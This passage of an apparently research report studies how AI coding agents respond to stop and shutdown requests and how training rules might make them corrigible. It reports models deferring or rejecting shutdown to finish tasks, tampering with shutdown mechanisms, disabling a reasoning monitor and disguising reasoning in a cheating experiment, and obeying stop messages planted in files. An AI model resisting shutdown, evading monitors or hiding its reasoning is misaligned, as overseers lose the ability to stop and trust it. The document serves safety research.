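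In gridworlds, agents trained on DReST scored nearly as high as possible on both usefulness and neutrality. Thorstad objects that the usefulness score doesn't reflect a real loss of performance, which he calls a *safety tax*. If the shorter episode offered 1 coin and the longer one 100, a neutral agent that chose each equally often would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent could collect 100. Thornley's team acknowledges that its measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

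Hudson also objects that the method can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The method would be hard to use for a coding agent too, because the trainer would need to know the best result achievable at each length, and many repairs are worth nothing until they are complete.

### When an agent should cause a stop

The rules place different demands on the trainer, even where they aim at the same indifference.

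| Rule | Reason to prevent a stop | Reason to cause a stop | What the trainer must estimate or build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility with Q-learning | None once learning has converged | None once learning has converged | The value of each action if interruptions never came |
| Continuation in a simulation | None if the simulation is convincing | None if the simulated task is no easier | A working copy of the task and its surroundings |
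| Fixed bonus | Yes, if the bonus is less than the agent expects to earn | Yes, if it is more | The return the agent gives up by stopping |
| Corrigibility Transformation | None, unless prevention is free | None | The return from each action if the agent refused |
| DReST | None from wanting a longer episode | None from wanting a shorter one | The best achievable result at each length |

Developers should not always want an agent to be indifferent to being stopped. Thorstad's reason for letting an agent invite a shutdown before a catastrophe also applies to smaller mistakes. If a coding agent finds that its migration script is deleting customer records, it should halt and alert someone. A rule that makes the agent indifferent to stops gives it no reason to halt unless the original reward already accounts for the lost records.

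A fixed bonus would encourage the agent to raise the alarm, but it would also encourage false alarms when a task is hard. To prevent this, a developer would have to reward the alarm only when there was a real problem, which means grading the agent's reason for causing the stop.

In the *off-switch game*, an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent also treats a stop request as evidence against continuing. It accepts a shutdown because it tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Hudson notes that this result may not hold when the agent has only partial information. The result also depends on the agent already trying to satisfy the person's preferences, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

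### Trials with language models

Most of the evidence for these rules comes from gridworlds. Thornley's team extended its work to language models in 2026, but the near-optimal scores Thorstad reports are for gridworld agents.

Hudson tried the Corrigibility Transformation on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, using only a prompt. The models received 64 coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected an intention to cheat. When told how to disable the monitor and given the goal of passing the tests without being caught, the models disabled it in 73.4% of cases. With a prompt based on the transformation, they disabled it in 1.0%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%, almost entirely because of a change in Kimi-K2.5.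 The rate of successful cheating stayed around 90%.

This is weak evidence for the transformation as a training rule. The revised prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to actually do it. The models may simply have followed that instruction, and the experiment had no comparison prompt that only told them to leave the monitor on. The experiment also did not update any weights, so it cannot show whether rewarding a language agent with its predicted return would teach it to accept a stop.

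## What current agents do when told to stop

Developers mostly keep their training methods private, but tests on existing models show how agents respond to stop requests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent tests. Each test cuts off a recording of an agent at work partway through, inserts a stop request and asks a model for the next response. The model can terminate, defer, reject the request or check the request's signature against a key supplied in advance in the model's instructions. Deferring, rejecting or issuing another task command, which the software blocks, counts as non-compliance.

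The team tested seven models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from Terminal-Bench 2 and 50 recorded SWE-chat sessions. It inserted each of six stop requests at ten positions, for a planned total of 63,000 tests. The requests were a plain instruction to stop, a message that a human overseer wants an emergency halt, and messages about a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a token budget that is 95% used.

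Overall non-compliance was 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but rates varied widely between models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
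| GPT-5.6-Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or malformed ones. The models registered a stop in 96.8%, 90.3% and 96.7% of all tests. Some of the recorded non-compliance also looks like misuse of the interface. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain stop requests, the highest rate for any model and request there. But among all models' non-compliant replies to that request that had a usable label, 46% accepted the request in words and then chose "defer".

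### When the agent cannot check who is asking

Before adding signatures, the team ran the same requests on the two benchmarks as plain text, with no way to verify them. Non-compliance was much higher than with signatures, reaching 47.5% for Qwen on Terminal-Bench, but the plain-text rates include empty or malformed replies and the rates with signatures do not. It is fairer to compare the share of replies that failed to stop for any reason.

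| Model | SWE-bench, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.6% | 8.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.4% | 16.0% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

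On this measure, removing the signature roughly doubled the average failure rate, from 3.2% to 6.6% on SWE-bench and from 9.7% to 17.3% on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek's failure rate on Terminal-Bench fell instead, perhaps because the signature protocol had given it more ways to produce a reply that registered no decision.

### Reasons for carrying on

A separate model labelled the reasons agents gave for not complying in the signed runs. The agent put the task first in 12% of the labelled replies on SWE-bench, 26% on SWE-chat and 22% on Terminal-Bench, and said the work was nearly finished in 14%, 8% and 5%. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown but still deferred it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

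A reward based only on finished work could produce this behaviour, but so could a tendency to give the original instructions too much weight. Other replies gave different reasons or none. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39%), and most of those replies came from Qwen. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. The reasons agents state may not be the actual causes of their behaviour.

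If agents resist because their work is unfinished, non-compliance might rise as they get closer to finishing. On SWE-bench, it rose unevenly from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. Most of the increase came from DeepSeek, which went from 1.6% to 6.1%, while the average for the other six models rose from 0.1% to 0.4%.

On Terminal-Bench, the overall rate peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, but individual models showed opposite trends. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer late requests suspicious, while DeepSeek's rose from 1.0% to 8.7%. SWE-chat showed no clear trend. Late resistance therefore seems to depend on the model. It would make a fixed compliance reward less effective late in an episode.

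*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) found a similar pattern in older models working on a live server. The agents were running a routine health check when a halt notice arrived after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 trials. When the notice came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials, but only after finishing the remaining commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested with the notice in the server's output, stopped in 16 of 20. In a further test of six models, software that ended the agent's loop as soon as the notice appeared stopped the agent in all 120 trials, while the models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120.

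Neither study tests whether agents try to prevent a stop from taking effect. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) does test this, and Biyani and colleagues summarise it as finding that some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task.

### The budget warning

Among the unsigned requests, agents failed to comply most often with the token-budget warning, at 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. They failed to comply least often with the message from a human overseer, at 0.9% and 3.1%. The difference between the budget warning and the next-highest request is clear on SWE-bench, where the latter had a rate of 6.3%. It is less certain on Terminal-Bench, where the plain stop request had a rate of 23.7% and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

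The warning tells the agent to "terminate immediately", but it also implies that 5% of the budget is left. In one run with the signed warning, Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Of the about 51 non-compliant replies to the signed warning on SWE-bench, only about seven were labelled as treating it as a deadline.

Training under budgets may teach agents to finish before a cut-off, and they may then respond to a stop request by trying to finish, but this hasn't been tested. Giving truncated rollouts a score of zero encourages agents to finish in time, and loss-only masking usually does too. SWE-Master's turn notices could strengthen this effect by telling the agent when the limit is close. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a related method called ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward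 to any response over a token limit and tightens the limit over successive rounds, so the model learns to shorten its reasoning. This supports the idea that budgets teach agents to finish before a cut-off, but it doesn't show that agents respond to stop requests in the same way.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, observed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more decisive about finishing tasks as it approached its context limit. According to Fortune (2025), Cognition also saw the model cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of context space. These observations don't establish that training under budgets caused the behaviour.

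Other evidence suggests that agents manage budgets too poorly to fit the hypothesis easily. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave a small open coding model enough tokens for about two attempts at each of 136 repair tasks. The model solved 57.9% when told about the budget and 60.7% when given an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A running countdown did no better than a neutral message. An agent that had learned to plan around limits should have benefited from this information, although a budget of about two attempts leaves little to plan.

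In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents used up their budget of 5 million tokens and had to be cut off, even though they had a tool for submitting their work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both runs instead ended with less than half of the API budget spent, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. The paper attributes the early stopping to poor calibration about how much an agent can do in a few hours, though it could also be a habit learned from budgets.

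Researchers could first test the hypothesis without any training by sending the same stop order with different reasons attached, such as "95% of the token budget is used" and "95% of the files are indexed", or with an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead. The irrelevant sentence is necessary because, in the Nabi study, adding one raised the success rate by 7.2 points over adding nothing. If only the budget wording increased non-compliance, the hypothesis would be more plausible. If both mentions of 95% increased it, the cause might be the suggestion that the task was nearly done.

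### Stop requests from the wrong source

An agent can also stop too readily. Biyani and colleagues hid the message about a human overseer in files and query results that the agent read during Terminal-Bench tasks. These requests did not come from the operator, so the right response was to keep working. The table compares them with unsigned requests that had the same wording but came from the test software.

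| Model | Stopped for the operator's request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 81% (26 of 32) |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 47% (15 of 32) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 38% (12 of 32) |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 16% (5 of 32) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 16% (5 of 32) |
| Fable 5 | 96% | 3% (1 of 32) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82% | 0% (0 of 32) |

Across all six requests, the models that stopped most readily for the operator also tended to obey planted requests, with DeepSeek as the main exception. Rewarding every stop would therefore be a mistake, because it would also train agents to obey anyone who can put text in a file. With this wording, however, Fable, Kimi and DeepSeek nearly always stopped for the operator and seldom for a planted message, even without a signature to check.

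In Munirathinam's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the halt notice arrived in the output of a server command, and Munirathinam counted stopping as compliance. Under a rule that only the operator can stop the agent, the same behaviour could count as a failure. Trainers therefore have to decide which sources have the authority to stop the agent before they can score a stop.

### Testing the scoring rule directly

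These tests provide little evidence about which training rule is best, because the models differ in many ways and their developers don't disclose how they score interrupted episodes. Hudson varied the reward for accepting a shutdown and measured compliance, but in small simulated worlds. No published study appears to have trained language agents with different scoring rules for interrupted episodes and then measured whether the agents obey stop requests.

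The high compliance of current models is also weak evidence that a scoring rule is safe. In the earlier example, the update per stop request was proportional to c(1 − c), where c is the probability of complying. This factor is 0.25 when c is 50% and 0.0099 when c is 99%, so a harmful rule would have about 1/25 as much effect on an agent that almost always complies as on one that complies half the time. An experiment should therefore start with a less compliant model. Qwen 3.5 9B is a candidate because it failed to comply with a plain, unsigned stop request in 78% of 50 SWE-bench tests and is small enough to train repeatedly.

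The experiment would give several copies of the model the same coding tasks and send a signed stop request at a random point in half of the episodes. Random timing keeps the agent's behavior from affecting its chance of being stopped. The copies would differ only in how the trainer treated the interrupted episodes. The predictions below use the earlier group of eight, where c is 50%.

| Treatment of interrupted episodes | Predicted update toward complying, per request |
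|---|---|
| Complying scores 0, no mask | −0.25 |
| Loss-only masking of episodes that ended in a stop | −0.125 |
| Full exclusion of episodes that ended in a stop | −0.083 |
| Full exclusion of every episode with a stop request | 0 |
| Complying scores 1, ignoring the request scores 0 | +0.25 |

Another copy would train without any stop requests to show how much compliance changes for other reasons. Each version would need several training runs to separate the effect of the scoring rule from chance differences between runs.

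To test the budget hypothesis, the researchers would repeat every version under both a generous token limit and a tight one where truncated episodes score 0. If the hypothesis is right, compliance should be lower under the tight limit, especially with budget warnings.

After training, the researchers would measure task success and how the agent responds to stop requests with new wording, both in replayed recordings and in live episodes. They would also plant false requests and send messages that only change the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* found that such changes remain difficult for six strong models. An agent that treats every interruption as an order to stop would be of little use.

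The worked example would hold for real agents if the first three treatments reduced compliance relative to training without stop requests, but excluding every interrupted episode did not. If all the treatments gave similar results, other training would probably matter more than the scoring rule, in line with Thorstad's argument about generalisation.

A second stage would make stops depend on what the agent does, for example by interrupting half of the episodes in which it edits a live database directly. This would test whether masking makes risky methods more common, which can't be tested with random stops. The second stage should also include a run at the per-turn interruption rate that Baumann and colleagues measured among real users, where any effect on compliance could take much longer to appear.
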